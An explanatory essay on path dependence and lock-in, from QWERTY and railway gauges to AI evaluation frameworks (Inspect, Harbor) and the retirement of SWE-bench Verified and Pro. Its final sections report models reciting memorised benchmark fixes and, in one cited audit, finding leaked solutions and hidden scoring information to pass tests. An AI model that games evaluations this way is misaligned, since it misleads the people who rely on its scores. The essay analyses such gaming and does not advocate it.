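This small study tested whether experienced typists should switch, so it could not show which layout a beginner should learn. But its retraining times agree with later results. In 1973, after 104 hours on the Dvorak keyboard, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than before they switched. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had regained at most 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study had a comparison group that practiced equally on QWERTY, and that practice might have produced a similar or larger gain.

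For people who have fully learned Dvorak, its estimated advantage over QWERTY is modest. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put it at 2–6% at most, while the design researcher Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged a popular story about a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, used a QWERTY machine to beat Louis Taub, who typed by hunting for the keys on a rival machine, the Caligraph. Some histories say that this win secured QWERTY's dominance. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests, so QWERTY evidently did not succeed because of a single result. McGurrin won another contest within weeks at 95.8 words per minute, just ahead of May Orr at 95.2. In February 1889 Thomas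 Osborne reached 142 words per minute over five minutes on a Caligraph.

David's explanation, however, depends more on typing instruction than on any contest, and the critics have less evidence about instruction. They argue that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves but, as Puffert points out, the critics do not show that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

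### Three degrees of path dependence

After their work on the keyboard, Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that economists were using "path dependence" to mean three different things.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, someone parts their hair on the left once, on a whim, and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice later turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people did not take a better option that was feasible and that they knew about or could have recognised.

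Suppose every AI laboratory adopts the same benchmark. The path dependence is first-degree if an equally good benchmark was available. It is second-degree if researchers later discover a flaw that nobody could have foreseen. It is third-degree if the flaw is already known and a corrected benchmark is ready, but the laboratories keep the old one even though they would gain by moving after all switching costs.

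Only the third case is an avoidable inefficiency. The first involves no loss. In the second, people did as well as they could with what they knew, and once they know better, switching may cost more than it is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis count the expense of getting everyone to agree as part of that cost, so on their definition, users behave efficiently when they keep an inferior standard because a joint move would cost more than it gained.

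Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the role of knowledge with an example of Arthur's. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 19 after ninety others have adopted it, while technology B starts at 4 and reaches 31. Users who look only at the current payoff all choose A. If they know that about a hundred people will eventually join and that everyone's payoff depends on the final number, they can all choose B. If nobody knows how B would develop, choosing A is at worst a second-degree error. A third-degree error requires somebody to know that B is better and still not profit from that knowledge, as they might by buying the rights to B and subsidising its first users. Liebowitz and Margolis call such conditions "very restrictive". The conditions are less restrictive for free evaluation tools, because their owners cannot recover a subsidy from later sales.

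David thought these categories missed the point. In his 1997 paper *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, he argued that path dependence is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for market failure. It is not sufficient because history may lead to one of several equally good outcomes, and it is not necessary because markets also fail for reasons unrelated to the order of events, as when a factory owner pollutes a river and ignores the harm to people downstream.

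David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, argues that the third degree also has a logical problem. If everyone knew they would gain from a move even after paying every cost of arranging it, rational people would already have moved. The definition therefore rules out nearly all cases in advance, so a shortage of examples proves little. David uses "lock-in" in a weaker sense, to mean a stable state, good or bad, that people leave only if something outside it changes.

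David would also count costs that the three degrees leave out. Around 1999, companies and governments were repairing software that stored years as two digits and might fail in 2000. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, estimated that the repairs would probably cost $300 billion. By then it was sensible to pay for them, but a different choice years earlier might have avoided much of the expense. An accountant who always starts from the present situation would record the repairs as a good investment and miss the original mistake.

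The same paper argues that the critics should carry the burden of proof. Where network effects are strong, economic theory gives no reason to presume that markets choose the best standard, so anyone who claims QWERTY is the best should have to show it. David is right that the presumption disappears, but this is not evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Anyone who wants users to bear the cost of switching still has to show what they would gain.

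### A layout that suited its machine

Both sides had paid little attention to how well QWERTY worked on the typewriters of its day. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, tested this with an 1896 Remington, whose typebars hung in a circle. Neighbouring typebars were particularly likely to jam when used in succession. Numbers and punctuation marks separated some letters, but sixteen had to sit side by side.

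Kay worked out which pairs of letters would have been neighbours under three layouts, then counted how often those pairs occur in Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*.

| Layout | Risky pairs in the novel | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | One in about 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | One in about 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | One in about 14 words |

On this machine, QWERTY was clearly the best of the three. Kay concludes that it would have beaten Dvorak however often history was rerun, and that its success is close to a case of first-degree path dependence. The counts do not show whether it deserved to beat the Ideal keyboard, though, because the Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters had no typebars to jam.

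Kay's own history also supports David's account of lock-in. In 1897 the Underwood company introduced a typewriter that struck the front of the paper, so typists could see their work. Its typebars were arranged differently, which undid Sholes's careful spacing. On this machine the Dvorak layout would have jammed less than QWERTY, but Underwood used QWERTY because it was already the universal standard. Jamming remained a nuisance until IBM's Selectric typewriter eliminated it in the 1960s.

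Liebowitz and Margolis treat QWERTY's spread abroad as a sign of quality, since an early lead in the United States should have counted for little elsewhere. But typewriter makers changed the layout for French, Italian and German, and Kay finds that these versions suited their languages well. They made no version for Spanish, and Spanish speakers use QWERTY even though the letter pairs that distinguish it from its variants occur 1,330 times in a Spanish novel, compared with once for the Italian version's pairs. Kay tentatively suggests that the Spanish market seemed too small to justify a new layout and that American manufacturers dominated exports.

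David's explanation of how QWERTY became entrenched holds up better than his conclusion that it was the wrong standard. Typists, employers and manufacturers had reasons to follow one another, and QWERTY outlived the machine it was designed for. However, the Navy trial cannot support the claim that everyone has been using the wrong keyboard at great cost. Puffert also accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that switching would cost more than it gained. The 1890s remain uncertain because nobody has established how much typing instruction came from manufacturers and how much from independent schools that taught QWERTY.

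The reason QWERTY persists may also have changed. A computer user can now select the Dvorak layout in software without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and by 1985 Apple was selling a computer with a switch for changing to Dvorak. Experienced typists now stay with QWERTY mostly because of the time and effort of relearning, which they would face even without a network effect.

### How railway gauges spread

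Just over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Puffert traces this gauge to horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle in northern England, where the engineer George Stephenson gained early experience. Stephenson used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for builders in Britain, continental Europe and North America. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches for that line. If that team had won the contract, much of the world might now use the wider gauge.

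Later railways usually copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another width. A common gauge let trains run straight through onto a neighbour's track, so passengers and goods didn't have to change trains at the boundary. A single company also found it hard to change gauge gradually, because any new wheels or track had to fit the equipment already in use. The gauge therefore survived long after all the original equipment had worn out.

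These network effects were mostly local, since a railway gained from matching its neighbours' gauge but hardly at all from matching a line on another continent. Many early builders expected to serve only local traffic, so different regions started with different gauges. From the late 1830s some engineers chose wider gauges to make room for more powerful locomotives, and from the 1860s others chose narrower ones that could follow sharp curves through mountains. North America had six gauges in widespread use by the 1870s. Because railways copied their neighbours, gauges became uniform within each region, with costly breaks of gauge where regions met.

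AI evaluation could divide in the same way. Laboratories that exchange tests or compare scores have reason to share a method, while a group that has little contact with them may settle on a different one. Agreement within each group would not produce a single standard for the whole field.

Some regions later worked together to remove the breaks of gauge. In North America, long-distance traffic made a common gauge more valuable, and companies formed larger systems across several regions, so one management could change many lines at once. The remaining independent railways cooperated, and the continent soon had a common standard. In Britain, however, the Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for more than half a century, until 1892.

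Joint action was harder where a regional network had grown large before the benefits of changing gauge became clear. Spain's gauge became more of a handicap as its economy joined the rest of Europe's, but an estimated cost of $5 billion prevented conversion. Australia and India took about a century to make substantial progress toward a common gauge. Every region that adopted a common gauge chose one of the earliest gauges.

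Many railway engineers today would choose a somewhat wider gauge if they could start again, but they do not think the gain would justify rebuilding the network. Puffert attributes most of the inefficiency to a lack of foresight, since nobody in the 1830s could have known how traffic and locomotives would develop. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the inefficiency is therefore mainly second-degree path dependence. Gauge history still strongly supports David's broader point, because an early choice shaped the outcome for nearly two centuries.

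### What a claim of harmful lock-in needs

To show that a standard has trapped its users in something worse, a critic needs evidence that people knew about a better alternative and could have adopted it at the time, and that the gain would have exceeded the full cost of switching.

Meeting the first requirement takes a fair comparison, preferably by someone with no stake in the result. The Navy trial was neither fair nor independent. In AI evaluation, the people who propose a new benchmark often supply the evidence that it improves on the old one, so that evidence deserves the same caution. A fair trial should also give the old method equal attention, as Strong did by training the QWERTY typists too. A new test set may look much better than a neglected one whose errors somebody could have corrected in a week.

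The Dvorak keyboard did not exist when QWERTY became dominant in the 1890s, so it cannot show that typists or manufacturers chose badly then. It could still show that later users should have switched. More than ten years after Dvorak was invented, Time magazine reported that most manufacturers offered Dvorak machines but had sold only 1,000, so lack of availability was not the main obstacle by then.

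Fairly small differences in the estimated speed gain can determine whether retraining is worthwhile. Suppose a typist spends 100 hours retraining and becomes 10% faster, as Norman's figure might suggest. The typist recovers the lost time after about 1,000 hours of typing, or roughly six months of full-time work. If the gain is only 2%, recovery takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years. Retraining could easily be worthwhile for a professional typist at 10% but might not be at 2%. Strong's typists would never have recovered the time, since they fell behind the comparison group.

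Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that harmful lock-in is common. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experiments to see whether participants would stay with an inferior product over time, and found no case of it. But experiments can't easily reproduce a skill that takes a hundred hours to relearn, or a network that hundreds of organisations have built their work around.

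In Puffert's survey, the strongest historical candidate for lock-in is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. Scott, whom Puffert cites, estimates that larger wagons and matching equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. But railways could save little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, many of which belonged to coal mines. Regulations also required the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways changed to larger wagons only after the government nationalised both the railways and the coal mines following the Second World War.

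Here the better alternative was known and the potential gain was large, but the railways could not have achieved that gain unless the law and the ownership of the wagons changed. Scott did not estimate what those changes would have cost, so it remains unclear whether the case meets the third-degree test.

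## Evaluation software: moving to Inspect and Harbor

Since 2024, several organisations that test AI models have replaced their in-house software with a shared framework. Some published their reasons, which show how much other users mattered to them and how much the software itself did.

### What a framework does

Every test in Inspect, the framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024, has three parts. The task holds the questions and correct answers, the solver tries to answer the questions, and the scorer decides whether each answer is right. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses all three. For a multiple-choice test, the solver can be a single call to a model, and the scorer can just compare letters.

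Tests of AI agents require much more from the framework. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The framework has to set up a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without doing damage. It then gives the agent its instructions, records each step, stops the agent if time runs out and runs a program that checks the result.

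A test written for one framework therefore rarely runs in another unchanged. Someone has to specify its files, tools and time limits for the new framework and connect its scoring code. The scores can change even if the questions stay the same. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, moved more than 80 benchmarks into a framework called Harbor and found that small differences in prompts, tool settings or scoring scripts can shift a score by several points. SpreadsheetBench, for example, relied on Windows-only software to recalculate its workbooks. The team replaced that software with LibreOffice, which runs on other systems, and made 11 corrections to the scoring code.

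Without a shared framework, connecting 80 benchmarks to 22 agents takes 1,760 connections, one for each pair. If each benchmark and each agent connects once to a common framework, only 102 are needed. Every benchmark added to the framework is then available to all 22 agents, which is an indirect network effect.

### Apollo Research gives up its own framework

The most detailed account of such a move is Apollo Research's late-2024 post *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Apollo, an independent evaluator, had spent about a year developing its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it decided to retire that framework and build all new tests in Inspect. Its reasons fall into different economic categories.

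| Apollo's reason | For or against moving | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Teams can pool their work on common problems | For | Indirect network effect |
| Partners can run each other's tests without rewriting them | For | Direct network effect |
| Teams can compare code and share expertise | For | Direct network effect (Apollo calls this speculation) |
| The field needs good open-source tools | For | Neither |
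| Apollo loses control over design decisions | Against | Lasting loss |
| A general tool suits Apollo's needs less well | Against | Lasting loss |
| New features may take longer to arrive | Against | Lasting loss |
| Moving old tests may take weeks and introduce bugs | Against | Switching cost |

Some losses continue after the move is complete, so they are not switching costs. For example, Apollo's own framework prioritised type safety (catching mismatched kinds of data in the code), and Inspect did not. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, these losses belong to *D*, the extra benefit a party gets when the common standard is the one it prefers.

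In earlier collaborations, Apollo had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its tests for a partner's framework. It called Inspect a "Schelling point", meaning an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Apollo hoped others would follow, and argued that the benefits would compound as more developers used the same framework.

But the quality of the software might have justified the move anyway. Apollo expected migration to take weeks and Inspect to add features, such as secure sandboxes, that would take Apollo months to build. The trial also changed Apollo's mind about the risks. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Quality and network effects are hard to separate here because a framework with many users and contributors probably improves faster.

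Apollo moved without waiting for anyone else to commit. It was the only user of its old framework, so it had no network to lose, unlike the first evaluator to move in the invented case of ten, who would lose the benefit of nine other users. Apollo's move is good evidence that a shared framework can attract organisations with private tools. It is much weaker evidence about whether those organisations could later leave Inspect together for something better.

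### METR's move and the evidence of wider use

METR, an evaluator known for measuring the length of tasks AI models can complete, has also moved to Inspect. Its previous tool, Vivaria, let researchers set up tasks, run agents on them and review each step in a web browser. According to the tool's documentation site, *Vivaria*, METR is winding down work on new features and recommends Inspect for new projects. The notice doesn't give reasons or switching costs, so it doesn't show whether METR was following others.

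Vivaria is open source, and METR lets existing users keep using it, but they can expect fewer improvements and fewer new users. Farrell and Saloner's 1986 model describes users in this position, who lose when newcomers choose something else. METR's decision gives them a reason to move even if Vivaria works as well as it did before.

METR has since built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect, which probably makes it harder for METR to switch to another framework. AISI quotes METR engineer Mischa Spiegelmock calling Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

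These statements from Apollo and METR are the strongest evidence of Inspect's adoption. AISI adds that more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code by 2026 and that other government institutions, which it does not name, use the framework. The contributor count does not show how many people use Inspect, and AISI has an interest in presenting its framework as successful. Researchers have also adopted Inspect. *BenchMarker* mentions AstaBench, a set of tests for scientific research agents, as another project built on Inspect, and its own developers chose Inspect partly to encourage others to use it.

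The evidence about AI developers is weaker. hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a set of notes on a talk by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, lists Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok among Inspect's users. The list is second-hand, and it does not show whether these companies use Inspect for most of their tests or only a few.

### Why the shared test collection split up

Adoption can also have drawbacks. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, began in 2024 as a few examples of how to use Inspect and grew to more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 tasks. (AISI's figure of more than 200 evaluations probably counts the tasks.) Its maintainers explained in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) that they favoured tests that were well established, cited in research and comparable with existing results. This could reinforce an early lead,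 because a popular benchmark was more likely to get a ready-made version, which made it easier to use.

The collection kept all these tests in one software package, but a single installation cannot easily hold two tests that need different versions of the same code library. Putting each test in its own container, a sealed environment with its own software, solves this problem but makes the tests harder to install and develop. The maintainers also had to choose between checking every submission thoroughly and making it easy to contribute.

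On 8 May 2026, the Inspect Evals collection stopped accepting code for new tests and became a distributed register. Test authors now keep their code in separate repositories and submit a short file with its location. Each test installs independently, so an update to one cannot break another. Existing tests remain in the old package. *About the Register* compares the change to that of Helm charts (recipes for installing software), which also outgrew a single repository.

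Under the new system, most quality checks provide information to users but don't block a submission. The checks on outside tests are still fairly minimal, so a listing in the register is a weaker sign of quality than inclusion in the old package was. Also, under Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only people the maintainers have approved in advance can change the collection's own code.

In Arthur's model, each adopter of a technology adds the same gain as the one before. Here, each new test also added maintenance work, so maintaining all the tests in one place became harder as their number grew. Under the register, tests still benefit from a common framework but no longer all have to be maintained in one place.

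### Harbor and the pull of a popular benchmark

Harbor came from the makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents do practical jobs on a command line, such as configuring a system or fixing a program. They released the first version of Terminal-Bench in May 2025 and, according to Harbor's *Motivation*, were surprised that users built their own tests with its software and even trained models with it. Merrill and Shaw (2025) launched Harbor for these uses on 7 November 2025, in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*. It could run thousands of containers in the cloud, and developers could use the same tasks to test an agent and to train it.

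Merrill and Shaw report that virtually every leading AI developer had used the first Terminal-Bench, and they told readers to install Harbor to try the second. The benchmark gave people a reason to adopt Harbor before many other tests were available for it, an advantage that few new frameworks have.

A Harbor task is a folder of ordinary files. One file contains the agent's instructions, another describes the container it works in, and a settings file fixes the time limit and computing resources. In one of the 15 tasks in CompileBench, from the software company Quesma, the agent has to compile a 2003 version of the GNU coreutils programs. After the agent finishes a task, a test script checks its work and writes a score between 0 and 1 to a set location. The folder also includes a reference solution, which shows that the task is possible. Inspect evaluations are Python code that depends on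 Inspect, so a Harbor folder is probably easier for other software to read.

Quesma originally ran CompileBench on its own mixture of Go, Rust, Python and shell scripts. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* explains that maintaining this software took time away from the tasks, and that a common format would make it easier to work with other teams. Quesma worried that it would have to rewrite more than expected or that Harbor would lack a feature it needed. The move went "surprisingly smoothly" and removed a large amount of code, but CompileBench is small, and Quesma does not say how many hours the work took.

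Other projects have connected Harbor to their own systems. Documentation from NVIDIA and Marin, a project that trains language models, explains how to run Harbor tasks on their platforms, and AISBench's *Harbor Terminal-Bench* does the same for another testing tool. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded 1,122 stars (bookmarks) and 805 forks (users' own copies of the code) for Harbor in March 2026. People who contribute a benchmark to Harbor are asked to work from a fork, so the fork count may reflect contributors more than users. Neither figure shows whether Harbor has more users than Inspect.

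### Adapters and parity experiments

Most of Harbor's benchmarks were originally written in other formats and converted to Harbor's with an adapter. The adapter's author separates each task into instructions, environment, tests and solution, rebuilds the software environment and connects the original scoring code. The reference solutions should then all pass, and the author has to explain any that fail.

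The next step is a parity experiment, which checks whether the converted benchmark still measures the same thing. The author runs the original and the Harbor version with the same agent, model, prompts and settings, usually three times each. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* treats the versions as matching if their score ranges overlap. In the guide's example, the original scores 44.0, 45.5 and 46.1, and the Harbor version scores 43.8, 45.0 and 45.6. These ranges overlap, so the adapter passes.

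This rule is rather lenient. Suppose the original scored 40, 45 and 50 and the Harbor version scored 49, 54 and 59. The ranges would overlap by one point, so the adapter would pass even though its average was 9 points higher. Extra runs would make passing easier, because they can widen the ranges but never narrow them. Shi and colleagues describe a stricter rule that requires the two averages to agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors (the uncertainty in each average). In this example, the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the adapter would probably fail.

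Cost also limits the checks. The parity experiment for CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 security tasks, covered only 10 of them. RExBench asks agents to extend published AI research. For one of its two tasks, AISI's *Evals* gives scores of 100% in Harbor and 66.67% in the original over three runs, a difference that could come from a single failed run.

An adapter can pass these checks and still have a serious fault. For GAIA2, a benchmark that puts agents in simulated apps, all 800 reference solutions passed, and the adapter went through a parity experiment on 100 tasks. But when reviewers examined four of the benchmark's hardest tasks, they found that the adapter never triggered the simulated events the scoring program was waiting for, so every attempt at those tasks ran out of time, whatever the agent did. The parity experiment had used GAIA2's own agent, so it may not have run the part that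 failed.

Parity also cannot detect a fault that the original and the copy share. Shi and colleagues found that SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 software tasks, had 15 invalid reference solutions and 9 tasks whose solutions timed out. Across more than 30 benchmarks, reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. Moving a benchmark can therefore also expose its faults. Correcting them improves the test, but people can no longer compare its scores directly with the old ones.

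This work is substantial. Each adapter needs automated checks and approval from one to three trained reviewers and a team leader. Shi and colleagues count more than 10,000 review comments on over 80 adapters, or very roughly 125 each, though automated reviewers probably wrote some of them. This count is the closest thing to a measurement of the effort of moving evaluation code, since Apollo's "weeks" was a forecast, but it doesn't show how many hours or how much money the work took.

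### Running Harbor tasks inside Inspect

Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, makes *Inspect Harbor*, a package that runs Harbor tasks inside Inspect, so evaluators don't have to choose between the two frameworks' collections of tests. With one command, a user can download a benchmark from Harbor's registry, run it in a sandbox and save the results in Inspect's logs. piwheels' *inspect-harbor* lists 22 releases between 12 February and 20 May 2026. Its maintainers have to keep up with changes in both frameworks. In April, for example, Harbor's *News* announced tasks that split into several steps, each with its own instructions and scoring.

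The package lets Inspect run tests written in Harbor's format, but it doesn't let Harbor run tests written for Inspect. This makes Inspect more attractive to users, who can run tests from both collections. It also gives authors a reason to prefer Harbor's format, because those tests can reach users of both frameworks, while tests written only for Inspect reach only Inspect's users. If both groups respond to these incentives, Harbor's format could become the usual way to write agent tests while many evaluators continue to run them in Inspect.

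The combined catalogue also lists some benchmarks in more than one version, so a benchmark's name no longer identifies a test precisely. SWE-bench Verified has a version written for Inspect and a Harbor version, each with 500 tasks. Frontier-CS, a set of computer science problems, has 238 tasks in one version and 172 in the other. SWE-bench Pro has two Harbor versions, one of which blocks access to GitHub so that agents cannot look up the answers.

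The choice of agent software can also matter. Meridian's package uses a standard agent by default, which may not be the one used in the parity experiment. Shi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks selected from the adapted benchmarks. It passed 28.0% with OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, and 19.5% with Terminus-2, the agent from Terminal-Bench, a difference of seven tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, which covers a slightly different set of runs, reports 24.7% and 21.2% and finds that chance could explain the gap. Across all nine models tested, however, it finds a clear disadvantage for Terminus-2 on tasks that need an image, because Terminus-2 cannot process images. Among the image tasks that a model solved with only one of its two agents, the successful agent was Terminus-2 once and the alternative (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI, depending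 on the model) 12 times.

### How much lock-in is left

Inspect has an MIT licence, according to VIPS's *Inspect AI*, and Harbor has an Apache 2.0 licence. Both let anyone copy, change and build on the code. The owners cannot make switching harder by withdrawing permission to use the existing code, and they cannot block a converter as Nintendo blocked Atari's.

Users who dislike a change can keep their own copy, but they then have to maintain it. The copy may gradually stop working with tests that other people write for the main version, so its users would lose some of the network benefit. An open licence also gives users no say in what the maintainers do next, which was one of Apollo's main concerns. To gain some influence, Apollo planned to contribute code and discuss improvements with Inspect's developers.

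Converters have reduced lock-in more for the tests themselves than for the systems that organisations build around them. METR has a cloud platform that runs on Inspect, and AISI has published a playbook that covers computing, security and model access as well as the evaluation framework. AISI designed it so that teams can adopt the parts separately, but an organisation that used the whole system would have to replace or reconnect much of it if it left Inspect, even if every test ran elsewhere unchanged.

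Old results are another part of the installed base. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results, with a way to export them from frameworks such as Inspect. If two sources report different scores for the same model, its database keeps both and records how each source ran the test. The common format would let a laboratory change frameworks without losing its records, although old scores would still not be comparable with new ones if the test conditions had changed.

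AI coding agents have probably reduced the time and cost of migration, but this is an inference. Shi and colleagues built a tool that helps agents write adapters, and Harbor publishes a version of its adapter guide for coding agents, but neither source compares the time or cost with and without an agent. Evidence from another kind of software suggests that translating code is easier than preserving what it does. *ScarfBench* (2026) asked agents to move Java business applications from one framework to another. The best agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. When it moved whole applications, 87% compiled, but only 12% passed tests of their behaviour. The models tested are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and evaluation code may be easier to move than a business application.

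If coding agents mainly help write adapters faster, more of the remaining work will be checking them. Parity experiments still require repeated runs on both versions, and someone has to investigate when the scores disagree. Easier migration also wouldn't remove the network effect, which was most of the reason the ten evaluators kept their old method. A good converter can preserve most of the benefit of having other users, so its accuracy may matter more than the work of rewriting the tests.

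## Replacing a dominant coding test and keeping scores comparable

An adapter can move a test from one framework to another, but the test itself may stop being useful. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in August 2024, and announcements of new models came to include scores on it as standard. Eighteen months after the release, OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and recommended a replacement test. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. The episode gives some idea of how hard it is to stop using a popular benchmark and what users lose when they do.

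### How SWE-bench scores a model

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user who finds a bug in a project opens an "issue" describing it, and a programmer who fixes the bug submits a "pull request" containing the new code and tests for it. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks built from pairs of issues and pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests.

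OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how SWE-bench is scored. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check whether the model has fixed the bug. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test of both kinds passes, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks solved.

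This makes scoring inexpensive and automatic. But the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so a different correct fix may fail. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue describes a function that ignores a setting called "copy". The tests require the function to give a warning with exact wording, which the maintainers had settled in a discussion that the model cannot see. A model could fix the reported problem sensibly and still have almost no chance of passing.

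### Why OpenAI built a smaller version

OpenAI was using SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, where a test that understates what a model can do is a safety problem. Working with the benchmark's creators, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. They objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%, and the review removed 68.3% of tasks overall. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, along with new software that ran each task in its own container.

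With the same agent software, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Easier tasks may explain some of the rise, since fewer than 10% of the tasks in Verified would take an engineer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had mostly removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

Verified was cleaner than the original and easier to run, and both a leading developer and the original authors backed it. These advantages did not depend on how many people used it, so its early spread is poor evidence of a network effect. The network effect probably came later, when a developer announcing a new model knew that readers would compare its Verified score with rivals' scores. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies also use coding scores to decide which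 tools to buy.

### Broken tasks and remembered answers

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It published its answer on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that does not appear in the issue. In 26, the tests checked for features not requested in the issue. The other seven had assorted faults.

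The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI examined, all of which o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If each of them required inside knowledge to pass, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, slightly above the best score at the time.

Scores later rose well above that ceiling. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, reports that by September 2026 the top score on vals.ai, a site that ranks models, was 97%. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. Newer models may be better at guessing what a project's tests will check for, and they may also have seen the answers.

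OpenAI had first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company thought almost impossible. In one task, which involved the web software Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

To see whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the set. GPT-5 was given the answers and had 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. In cases of strong contamination, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited one task's description and fix,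 including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

OpenAI published examples but not a count of how many tasks each model had memorised, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Memorisation does not show that anybody cheated, because developers commonly train on open-source code, which is where these tasks and their solutions come from. OpenAI warned of this when it launched Verified. The two faults also make each other worse, because a test with a hidden requirement favours a model that has memorised how the programmers met it.

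OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed, and had already been reporting Pro scores for some months.

### The replacement fails its own audit

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks from public and private projects. Its makers chose private code and code under "copyleft" licences to discourage developers from training on it. Copyleft licences require anyone who passes on modified versions to share them on the same terms. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that leading models scored roughly 23% on Pro at its release, when comparable models scored above 70% on Verified, and warns that harder tasks explain some of the gap. OpenAI's contamination check found that models had memorised some of Pro too, but less than of Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete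 fix word for word.

On the 731 public tasks, the best score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported a new audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. OpenAI publicised the post on 9 July, according to a Chinese news report from Sina, *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026).

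| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Tasks found broken | 82 | 200 in an AI-assisted review, 249 in a review by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Some of Pro's broken tasks reject correct solutions, as in Verified, but others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, which helps explain how models scored so well. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of those passes came from broken ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* also cites an audit in which models found leaked solutions and hidden information about the scoring, and did substantially worse once the auditors removed this material.

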